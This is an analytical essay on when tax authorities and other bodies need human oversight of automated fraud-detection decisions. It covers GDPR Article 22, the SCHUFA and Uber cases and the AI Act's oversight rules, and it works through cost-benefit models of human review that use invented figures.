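Researchers had reasons to expect that auditing by machine could make people either more or less honest. People may fear a machine more because they think it is accurate and can't be swayed by excuses. But they may feel less ashamed when a machine catches them, because it can't think badly of them. Earlier experiments supported the second idea. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites Cohn and colleagues (2022), who found that people cheated more when they dealt with a machine, and Biener and Waeber (2024), who found that people reported random draws more honestly to a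 human than to a chatbot. In those experiments, however, nobody could detect a lie. When people risked a fine and knew how the check worked, it made little difference whether a human or a machine did the checking.

The experiment deliberately left out much of what makes tax different, such as civic duty and the harm that evasion does to others. Participants also made only one decision, for a modest reward, while a business owner files every year and can learn from experience what the authority notices. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that automated monitoring does not always deter people. An early version of the paper cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who compared taxi and Uber drivers. Uber drivers took more unnecessary detours than taxi drivers when surge pricing made detours profitable, even though Uber's software tracked its drivers more closely.

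A tax authority could respond by explaining its software, but taxpayers could use the explanation to hide their evasion better. Bachas and colleagues cite research showing that when firms learn that the authority has new information about them, they shift their evasion to items that are harder to verify. A café owner who knows that the authority can see her card payments may declare all of them and exaggerate her expenses instead. The authority could explain how an audit works and what the penalties are while keeping the selection formula secret. The laboratory experiment did not test this, so it is unclear how much an authority would have to reveal before people cheated a machine no more than they cheat a human.

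## What the law requires, use by use

Two EU laws limit a tax authority's freedom to decide how much it explains about its software and whether an official looks at a case before the bill goes out. The GDPR, which protects personal data, restricts serious decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. Whether the GDPR restriction applies depends mainly on whether a human took part in the decision, while the AI Act requirement depends mainly on what the software is for.

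### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, lists three conditions for this right to apply. There has to be a decision, it has to rest solely on automated processing, and it has to affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A tax bill meets the third condition because it has legal effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application also meets it, according to the GDPR's preamble.

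The Court treats this right as a prohibition, so a tax authority that violates it breaks the law even if the café owner never objects. She may not know that software decided her case.

There are three exceptions:

- Contract: the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- Legislation: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
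- Consent: the person has explicitly agreed.

A tax authority has no contract with taxpayers, and their consent would mean little because they cannot take their taxes elsewhere. It therefore needs legislation to fully automate its decisions. European lawmakers wrote in the GDPR's preamble that the law may authorise automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud and tax evasion, the standard example of a use without human oversight. They did not give bribery or prejudice among officials as a reason. A preamble only helps courts interpret a law, so a government that wants fully automated tax decisions still has to pass a law that authorises them.

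When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For decisions authorised by legislation, Article 22 mentions only "suitable measures". In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that such legislation must provide the same three rights, and must also require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and protection against discrimination. A fully automated tax assessment can therefore be lawful, but the café owner must be able to get an official to look at it. In practice this combines review on request with some institutional oversight.

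Even a permitted automated decision may not be based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Nationality, which the Dutch authorities' algorithm used in the childcare benefits affair, is not on the list of sensitive data. A system that uses it can still be unlawful, because the Court also requires safeguards against discriminatory effects.

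Finally, the person can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences. A tax authority that wants to keep its selection rules secret therefore has a reason to argue that selecting someone for an audit does not count as such a decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

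The Court rejected that defence. A low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so calculating the score was an automated decision, even though the bank made the final decision. Otherwise SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would not have had to, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have had to explain its decision to OQ but could not, because it did not know how the score worked. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, says the prohibition applies in so far as clients give the score "a determining role". The Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

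The judgment partly resolves Green's objection that adding a token human is enough to escape rules on "solely" automated decisions. If a bank employee refuses every applicant with a low score, the employee's involvement no longer exempts the score from Article 22. A decision can therefore count as automated in law even if a person formally approved it.

Officials who almost always follow good software may still have examined every file carefully. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would treat the software's accuracy as evidence against the office that used it.

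It is less certain how far the judgment applies within a single tax authority. The Court was concerned about three-party arrangements in which one body produces the score, another acts on it and neither can give the person a full explanation. An authority that scores the café owner and then assesses her tax has the score itself and must justify the bill. If it bought its scores from a company that kept the formula secret, its position would be much closer to the bank's.

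The third condition concerns the effect on the taxpayer, and an automatic penalty clearly meets it. An audit takes up the café owner's time and may mean paying an accountant, but it does not change what she owes, so a court might not consider its effect significant enough. Audit selection may therefore fall outside Article 22, and the law may allow a tax authority to remove officials from it without special legislation. This is also the stage where the argument for leaving them out is strongest.

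Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several cases. Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful. Two months later, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

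### Suspected fraud at Uber

The largest case under Article 22 so far concerns suspicion of fraud, though not in tax. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and not telling drivers enough about how it did so. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained, through a human rights organisation, about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling.

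Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems suspended some drivers whom they had classified as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Some drivers do take such detours for profit, as the comparison with taxis found. But a driver may also leave the shortest route because a road is closed, and software that has only the route data cannot always distinguish the two.

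Drivers with low customer ratings also lost their accounts, and according to the regulator some lost them permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, says these deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The deactivations were significant because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber.

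Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without human review. The regulator still considered the temporary suspensions unlawful. A tax authority could do similar harm with a temporary measure. If the café owner needs a 4,000 euro refund to pay her March rent, and software freezes it on suspicion until an official reviews the file in June, she may lose the premises even if the official then releases the full amount.

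Uber also said that drivers could dispute a suspension, but this did not satisfy the regulator either. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Her statement supports having a human review suspensions before they take effect, because a driver who has to request a review has already lost income by the time anyone hears the complaint.

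The law might allow a tax authority to use the same software in a way that it forbids Uber to. A platform has no legislation that authorises it to suspend people for suspected fraud, so it would normally have to rely on its contract with the drivers or on their consent. A tax authority may have such legislation, with review on request as one of the safeguards. This difference may seem odd, since taxpayers cannot leave the tax authority, just as drivers cannot ignore the loss of an account. The justification is that a parliament debated the automation and set conditions for it.

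Uber disputes some of the facts, saying it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the appeal is likely to matter for the line between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision. The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then.

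### How much involvement is enough

The regulator found no human involvement in Uber's deactivations, so the case does not show how much would have been enough. The regulator had published draft guidance on this question in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case warrants it, so routinely approving the software's decisions would not count.

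An article in the National Law Review draws a similar lesson from the fine. It advises companies to check whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation, and says routine approval is unlikely to suffice. The clerk with 200 files a day would probably fail this test, however much authority she has on paper, because an eight-hour day gives her less than two and a half minutes for each file.

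These criteria help expose a reviewer who only signs. They are less useful for showing whether a real reviewer improves decisions, since most of the American bail judges had full authority and still did worse than the algorithm. A tax authority could therefore satisfy the regulator with officials who add more errors than they correct.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

Article 22 remains in force in its original form. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, published by the British law firm Mills & Reeve in November 2026, still described the three exceptions as current EU law.

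In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules as part of a package of changes to digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the package would have turned Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that an organisation may leave a decision entirely to software even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

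In February 2026, the member states' governments began examining the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the text appears to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, and welcomes this. The changes could still return before the text becomes law.

The outcome matters less to tax authorities than to companies, because a government can already authorise automated tax decisions by legislation. A company like Uber has to justify its software under a contract or get people's consent.

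### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the duty of human oversight depends on what a system is used for. It applies to high-risk uses even when a human formally makes the final decision. In employment, these uses include recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation and disciplinary decisions, according to the National Law Review. An employer therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a manager sign each rejection.

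Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*).

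A person can hold these powers without approving every output, so Article 14 allows a human to be on the loop as well as in the loop. Green would object that having the power to override a system does not show that people use it well.

It is also hard to verify that oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources because AI systems are used in so many settings. For example, an inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but to learn whether the official would press it at the right moment, she would have to present faulty outputs and observe the official's response.

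The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them from August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, explains that lawmakers separated the changes to the AI Act from those to the GDPR because they had to act before that date. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. Until then, it does not require any tax authority to have people oversee its software.

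### Two people for one match

The AI Act requires more oversight for one use, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the preamble, in a copy published by Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. The arrest in Detroit after a false match is an example.

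An invented example shows what the second checker adds. A system proposes 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong. Each checker notices 60% of the wrong matches and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones.

| Who checks | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 45 |
| Two people who judge independently | 16 | 88 |
| Two people, the second of whom copies the first | 40 | 45 |

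Two independent checkers let through far fewer wrong matches than one, but they also reject about twice as many correct ones. Lawmakers accepted this loss because they considered a false identification worse than a missed one. A second checker who only repeats the first one's answer improves nothing, which is presumably why the law requires them to verify the match separately.

Requiring two checkers to confirm a match protects innocent people well, but it would be a poor defence against bribery, because a guilty person needs to bribe only one of them. If one official in ten takes bribes, independently of the others, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two officials can be bribed and only a 1% chance that both can. A tax authority worried about bribery would have to reverse the rule and require two signatures to drop a flag.

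*Article 14 Human Oversight* also quotes an exemption from the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can deprive someone of liberty or refuge, so lower stakes cannot justify the exemption. It instead takes account of the burden on the authorities.

### What remains uncovered

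The GDPR protects people, so it covers a café owner who trades in her own name but not a limited company. Article 22 therefore does not apply to decisions about the tax returns of companies, which can gain the most from a bribe.

Even for individuals, Article 22 protects only the person whom the decision harms. If an official dismisses a justified fraud flag to help a friend, or software wrongly clears someone, other taxpayers have no right under the article to have the decision reviewed. European data protection law therefore addresses people's fear of being falsely accused by the state but does little about their fear that it will let fraud go unpunished.

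Article 22 also does not require an authority to record why an official departed from the software or to check the reasons, so an authority could comply with it and still not know which of its officials take bribes to cancel penalties. Their records are checked only if other rules require it or the authority chooses to do so.

### Other legal designs

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened it. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as more permissive about automated decisions than EU law. A company can now base them on its legitimate interests, whereas in the EU it would need a contract, legislation or consent. But it must tell people about its automated decisions and let them contest the result, including by taking it to a human. Mills & Reeve warns that Uber's process might not have been lawful in Britain either.

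British law also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, an unofficial copy of the text. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person from their data, and a tax risk score is one example. The more an official's decision rests on the score, the harder it is to claim that a human made the decision, much as in the SCHUFA case.

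The British design depends on people knowing that they can ask for a human. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had this right. After a wrong automated decision, they would not think of asking unless the notice told them. The duty to inform people is therefore as important as the right itself, and the authority should put the information in the decision letter, where people will see it when they need it.

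Other countries have made or proposed similar rules. PPC Land reports that in 2026 Kenya's data regulator adopted a framework under which people must be able to take their objection to a human with the authority to reverse the outcome. In the United States, the proposed SECURE Data Act would require organisations to disclose profiling that drives decisions on healthcare, housing or employment, and to let people opt out of it.

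An opt-out makes more sense in those fields than in tax. A patient who refuses an automated assessment mostly bears the risk of a worse decision herself. A taxpayer with undeclared income would choose between software and an official based on which she expected to overlook it, and in a corrupt tax office she would often choose the official.

The EU has also begun to write rules for specific uses. According to IO+, the Platform Work Directive, which governments are still turning into national law, explicitly limits automated deactivation of platform workers. Once that is done, drivers like those at Uber will have protection specific to platform work, in addition to the general rule in Article 22.

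The table compares these rules with regard to tax fraud detection.

| Law | Trigger | Form of oversight | Treatment of tax fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Prohibited unless a contract, legislation or consent allows it, and then with human review on request | The preamble names it as a use that legislation may authorise; audit selection may fall outside the article |
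| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | A high-risk use, even if a human makes the final decision | People who can override the output and stop the system | No duty yet; later only for software that counts as high-risk |
| AI Act, two-person check | A match by a remote biometric identification system | Two people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it | Does not apply to the scoring of tax returns |
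| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Automation allowed on more grounds, with information and human review on request | A score counts as profiling, so relying heavily on it weakens a claim that an official decided |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated deactivation of platform workers | Explicit limits on such deactivation | Outside its subject |
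| SECURE Data Act (US proposal) | Profiling that drives decisions on healthcare, housing or employment | Disclosure and a right to opt out | Not among the listed subjects |

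## How to choose the oversight for a given use

The law leaves a tax authority a good deal of choice, so it has to decide how much oversight each kind of decision needs.

Some researchers have proposed grading oversight by risk. Krafft, Zweig and König (2022), in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, use a risk matrix to match accountability measures to uses. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* describes a matrix that rates the system separately from its use. A dating app lands in the green area even if nobody can explain how it picks matches, because its users joined voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial harm. Taxpayers, unlike the app's users, did not join voluntarily. A tax authority also has to rate the risk from its own reviewers, since in a corrupt office they may be a bigger risk than the software.

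### Six questions

- How much discretion does the decision need? Adding undeclared bank interest needs almost none. Deciding whether the café owner lied needs a lot.
- What does an error cost each side? A wrong flag harms the taxpayer, while a wrongly dropped flag harms everyone who pays in full.
- Can the authority undo the error? It can refund money, but it cannot give the café owner back a lease she lost while waiting.
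- How corruptible or biased are the reviewers? This depends partly on their powers. An official who can drop a flag alone has more to sell than one who can only recommend it.
- Do the reviewers know anything the system does not? An official who sees only the tax return and the score has no way to learn about the weddings.
- Can the affected person contest the decision? A taxpayer with a clear notice and enough time can point out many errors herself. A rejected job applicant may never learn that there was one.

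The answers can conflict. Setting a penalty requires discretion, which is a reason to involve an official, but a corrupt official can use that discretion to take bribes. Estimating rough figures for each answer helps to show which consideration is larger.

### When a reviewer is worth adding

Counting the errors a reviewer corrects and adds is not enough when some errors cost far more than others. A reviewer who can drop flags does more good than harm if

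(1 − p) × c × H > p × w × V + r

where

- p is the share of flags that are right,
- c is the share of wrong flags the reviewer catches,
- H is the harm a wrong flag does,
- w is the share of right flags she wrongly drops, by mistake or for a bribe,
- V is the loss from each of those, and
- r is the cost of one review.

The left side is the average harm she prevents per flag, and the right side is the average loss she causes, plus her time. All the figures in the table are invented.

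| | Audit selection | Penalty | Audit selection with logged overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right (p) | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong flags caught (c) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm of a wrong flag (H) | €500 | €20,000 | €500 |
| Right flags dropped (w) | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Loss from each (V) | €8,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Cost of a review (r) | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| **Gain per flag** | **€150** | **€1,000** | **€150** |
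| **Cost per flag** | **€360** | **€760** | **€104** |

Out of 100 flags at audit selection, 60 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 of them and saves innocent taxpayers 15,000 euros in time and accountants' fees. But she also drops 4 of the 40 correct flags, which loses 32,000 euros in tax, and her work costs another 4,000 euros. The authority would do better without her at this stage. At the penalty stage far fewer flags are wrong, but each wrong one does so much harm that the same reviewer is worth employing.

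If logging the reviewer's overrides cuts wrongly dropped flags from 10% to 2%, she is worth having at selection too, since the break-even rate is about 3.4%. But logging could also make her reluctant to override, and the gain would disappear if she caught fewer than about 35% of the wrong flags.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements, derives a closely related rule. Review pays when

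chance that the output is right < 1 − chance of an error after review − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error).

For example, if an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 40 euros and 5% of reviewed items are still wrong, review saves money on any item that is less than 91% likely to be right. The two rules are equivalent when a wrong flag costs as much as a wrongly dropped one. In tax these costs usually differ, so it helps to keep the rules separate. The paper also concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every decision, because the losses, the cost of review and the reviewers' skill vary.

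### Where the figures come from

An authority can estimate p from the results of past audits. To estimate c, it can borrow a method from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development that recommends planting known faults among the items reviewers check. The authority could add made-up tax returns that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation in the file, and count how many its officials clear. The paper also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. It advises against putting a decision in a review queue if reviewers have less time than a competent person needs.

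The authority can also use planted returns to measure w, but only the part due to mistakes, because nobody bribes an official to drop a made-up return. To find bribery, the authority still needs to audit a random sample of the real returns that officials drop.

An official who keeps all 20 planted fraud cases in a small test may still wrongly drop one in ten in the long run. According to a formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, an authority would need to see her keep all of 149 such cases to be 95% confident that she wrongly drops fewer than 2%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so 149 copies of the same false invoice would prove much less.

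### What the test leaves out

Above all, the test leaves out rights that people hold regardless of cost. If better software made 99% of penalty flags right, the reviewer in the example would gain only 100 euros per flag and cost 832. Under the test, the authority should then remove her, even though one in every hundred people it accused of fraud would be innocent. If people have a right to have somebody consider their case before the state accuses them of fraud, they keep that right however accurate the software is.

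The authority must therefore consider rights before it uses the test. Darapaneni and colleagues do this in their cost model, where decisions that the law reserves for humans stay with humans whatever the expense. The test can still help the authority design the oversight. In the example with 99% accuracy, a reviewer would be worth her cost if she wrongly dropped fewer than about 0.8% of correct flags, so the authority would need to make penalties hard to cancel.

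Averages can also hide who suffers the errors. A reviewer may pass the test overall while catching most of the wrong flags on people with local-sounding names and few of those on other people. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, as well as a good average. If no setting of the software meets every limit, the organisation should not automate, nor should it relax the limits after seeing the results. A tax authority could set such a limit for wrongful penalties in each group.

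Multiplying w by V assumes that officials drop large and small cases equally often, which is unlikely if they take bribes. If 90 of 100 correct flags are worth 1,000 euros each and the other ten are worth 71,000 each, the average, V, is 8,000. An official who drops ten at random costs the authority 80,000 euros on average, but one who takes bribes to drop the ten largest costs it 710,000, although w is 10% in both cases. The authority should instead add up the actual amounts lost in the dropped cases it audits.

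Finally, H depends on what happens after the decision. In the penalty example, review costs more than it saves once H falls below 15,200 euros. If the authority waited for the appeal before collecting, and appeals quickly corrected most errors, H might well fall below that amount. The argument for human review before every penalty would then have to rest on dignity rather than cost.

### Designs between the extremes

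An authority can keep an official in the process without letting them override the system freely. It can log overrides, and it can also require two officials to agree before anyone drops a flag. In the invented audit example, suppose the two officials judge independently, and the second sees only the returns that the first wants to drop.

| Who can drop a flag at audit selection | Gain per flag | Cost per flag |
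|---|---|---|
| One official, no log | €150 | €360 |
| One official, with a log | €150 | €104 |
| Two officials who both agree | €75 | €86 |

The second official makes wrong drops rare but also blocks half of the corrections, so the log works better here. The result changes for large companies. If a dropped case loses 80,000 euros and a needless audit costs the company 5,000, a log may no longer deter a bribe. With w back at 10%, review by one official would gain 1,500 euros per flag and cost 3,240, while review by two would gain 750 and cost about 374.

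Another option is to limit which flags officials may review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds. The software decides alone on cases with very high or very low scores, and people review those in between. In the paper's simulations, extra review brought very little benefit beyond a certain point. In audit selection, this design would also prevent officials from interfering with the most suspicious returns, whose filers have the most reason to pay a bribe. It is dangerous for penalties, because the software would accuse people with very high scores without any human review.

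When a confidence threshold decides which outputs people check, nobody checks the mistakes that the software made with high confidence. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in companies, therefore recommends that people regularly check a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their scores. For a tax authority, the sample has to include returns that the software did not flag, since they may contain fraud it was not trained to recognise. At 40 euros each, checking a random 200 out of 10,000 returns costs 8,000 euros, while checking all of them costs 400,000. Because the returns are picked at random, an official also cannot promise anyone that theirs will be left out.

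The amount of review needed depends partly on how errors spread. In the model of Darapaneni and colleagues, an unreviewed error can lead to others, so some review may be worthwhile even when it costs more than a typical error. If errors spread at the rate they assume and a typical error does harm equal to about a third of the cost of a review, reviewing about a fifth of the actions has the lowest total cost. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured these quantities in practice.

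A one-sided rule lets software decide only in the person's favour. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, says that its system may queue households for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects applicants well, but the Danish refund fraud shows the risk of applying the rule to large tax claims.

Review on request is the cheapest way to involve a human when people can recognise an error and feel able to report it. Their complaints help officials concentrate on cases where there is some reason to doubt the software.

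Authorities can combine these designs. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layers of oversight that depend on the stakes, in which people approve the system before use and monitor it while it runs, but decide individual cases only above a certain value or where the person affected is vulnerable. They warn that such layers fail when nobody knows who should pass a problem to whom.

### Tax enforcement, stage by stage

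The following choices are meant for an authority with reasonably good records, where most officials are honest but some take bribes. An authority with different problems might choose differently.

| Stage | What matters most | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Millions of returns; one secret exemption can spare a whole industry | Institutional: independent tests of the data, formula and exemptions |
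| Audit selection | A wrong flag costs little; a right one is worth a bribe | Software selects; an official may drop a flag only by logging a fact the software lacked; random audits of dropped and unflagged returns |
| Investigation | The auditor learns things that are in no database | A human investigates, and in large cases two do |
| Assessment by arithmetic | No discretion; easy to refund | Fully automated, with review on request |
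| Assessment by judgement | The taxpayer's account matters | An official decides and gives reasons |
| Penalty | An accusation of dishonesty, hard to undo | A human decides before the penalty takes effect; a second must agree to cancel a large one |
| Appeal | The taxpayer needs someone independent | A human who took no part in the case; results go to those in charge of the rule |

Audit selection is the hardest use to choose oversight for. In Senegal, inspectors seem to have had information about firms that the algorithm lacked, so ignoring them would be wasteful. A tax agency could let inspectors propose firms in writing and have a different team decide which firms to audit and carry out the audits. An inspector could then no longer threaten an honest firm with an audit on his own authority.

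Germany already varies human involvement by risk. Under a law in force since 2017, officials must manually check the cases that the risk management system identifies, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, and the system's technical details are secret. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) says that software may process low-risk cases fully automatically, which frees staff for the unusual ones. The law requires manual checks of suspicious returns even though Germans in the survey slightly favoured systems without supervision. Bundestag (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, adds that tax authorities must investigate the facts themselves and consider those that favour the taxpayer. An auditor with such a duty has to follow up the weddings, whereas under Robodebt people had to find the evidence that cleared them.

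Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025), in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration*, propose guidelines that also distinguish between stages. They accept false positives in audit selection, provided the authority keeps the error rate as low as feasible. They want a human second opinion when a taxpayer contests an automated decision, or when the decision would previously have needed human judgement. They also say that no significant consequence should follow from an AI decision alone, and that an official who relies on such a decision to rule against a taxpayer must understand it and explain it clearly.

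They also want authorities to classify each system by its risk of bias and harm, and to keep testing it after adoption. They prefer guidelines to binding law for now, partly because some of their demands are hard to turn into enforceable duties and the technology is still changing. But they say a tax authority should not experiment first and repair the damage later, as a technology company might.

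Their guidelines fit the table well for penalties and contested assessments, but they are less useful against bribery, which none of them mentions. They require an official to explain a decision against the taxpayer, but a bribed official decides in the taxpayer's favour. An authority worried about corruption therefore also needs reasons for favourable decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues would go further and have reviewers document why they agreed with the software, and have an auditor check a sample of those agreements.

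Nezhad Nisi and colleagues would like taxpayers to learn why the software chose them for audit. They cite a study of a fraud detection model developed with the Buenos Aires tax authority. The study found that a combination of explanation methods could eventually be good enough for tax decisions. To reveal less to evaders, an authority could explain the selection only after the audit.

### Traffic fines, welfare fraud, hiring and bail

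Issuing a speed camera fine requires no discretion, and the authority can easily refund it. Suppose that 98% of fines are right, a wrong fine does 150 euros of harm, and wrongly cancelling a fine loses 100 euros. An official reviews each fine for 3 euros, catching half the wrong ones and cancelling 1% of the right ones. Reviewing every fine then prevents an average of 1.50 euros of harm per fine and costs 3.98 euros, including the losses from wrong cancellations. If she reviews only contested fines, and 40% of those are wrong, each review prevents an average of 30 euros of harm and costs 3.60 euros. Review on request is clearly the better choice. It also provides a human reviewer for the people who seem to want one most, since the Americans who preferred a judge were considering a fine they disputed. A stop sign fine may depend on a police officer's account, in which case a human should weigh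 that account against the driver's if the driver contests the fine.

In welfare fraud, stopping payments calls for much more caution than opening an investigation. Suppose again that 40% of flags are right and the reviewer is as good as the unlogged one in the tax example, but a wrongly stopped benefit does 5,000 euros of harm because the claimant falls behind on rent, and a wrongly dropped flag loses 3,000. Her review then gains 1,500 euros per flag and costs 160. A human with access to payslips and the power to drop the flag should therefore decide before payments stop. *AllotNet* points out that the AI Act also counts software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. idw, a German science news service, describes a city that suspended a welfare system after growing criticism. One problem was that people had no effective way to contest the suspicion against them.

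The test is harder to apply to hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Applicants seldom learn of an error, so review on request does little for them. A manager has to judge things that are hard to score, but may also favour people like himself. In the Italian and German experiment, human review did not stop a biased AI from discriminating. The employer should fix the software first, then let a manager decide with written reasons and compare the results for different groups. It could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software ranked low. Outside audits may help, but the law has to specify them well. Darapaneni and colleagues report that few employers published the summaries required by New York City's law on hiring tools, and that the summaries' methods varied widely.

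Darapaneni and colleagues list bail among the decisions that suit a human in the loop. A good reason for this is that the state should not imprison someone awaiting trial before a judge has heard them. Accuracy is a poor reason, since most of the judges researchers measured did worse than the algorithm. The court can keep the judge but limit the judge's power to override the algorithm, as in audit selection, and show the judge how past decisions turned out.

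### How much public preference should count

Officials work on the public's behalf, so the public's preference carries some weight even when another option is more accurate. Green notes that there is no objective answer to how much discretion officials should have. Flexible treatment conflicts with equal treatment, and experts have no special authority to choose between them. This supports his proposal to require public approval. Taxpayers may also cooperate less with a procedure they consider unfair.

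A government can give some preferences less weight. People support human review partly because they believe it reduces errors, a belief that may be wrong, and their support also depends on which option a survey starts them with. A tax evader's wish to deal with an official he knows deserves no weight.

A majority may also be choosing for people whose situation it does not share. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide on benefits faster but less accurately. The public generally tolerated modest losses of accuracy in exchange for speed. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI, and non-claimants overestimated their willingness even when paid for accurate guesses.

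A simple average can hide such a disagreement. If claimants are 10% of the population, and 20% of them accept a system that 60% of everyone else accepts, a poll will show 56% in favour. Dong and colleagues conclude that policies meant to support vulnerable groups may need to consider minority views as well as popular opinion. The gap may be smaller for tax fraud detection because nearly everyone pays tax, but an employee whose employer deducts the tax has much less to fear from being flagged than a café owner who deals in cash.

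Public preference should therefore decide only between designs that respect people's rights and work acceptably well. Suppose a tax authority finds that having an official sign each assessment is about as accurate and expensive as automating assessments and offering quick human review on request. If taxpayers prefer the signature, the authority should provide it. If the signature adds errors, the authority should publish the figures, ask taxpayers again, and count separately the answers of people the software has flagged. A majority that still wants the official may reasonably accept some extra cost to itself, but it has a much weaker claim to accept extra wrongful penalties for other people.
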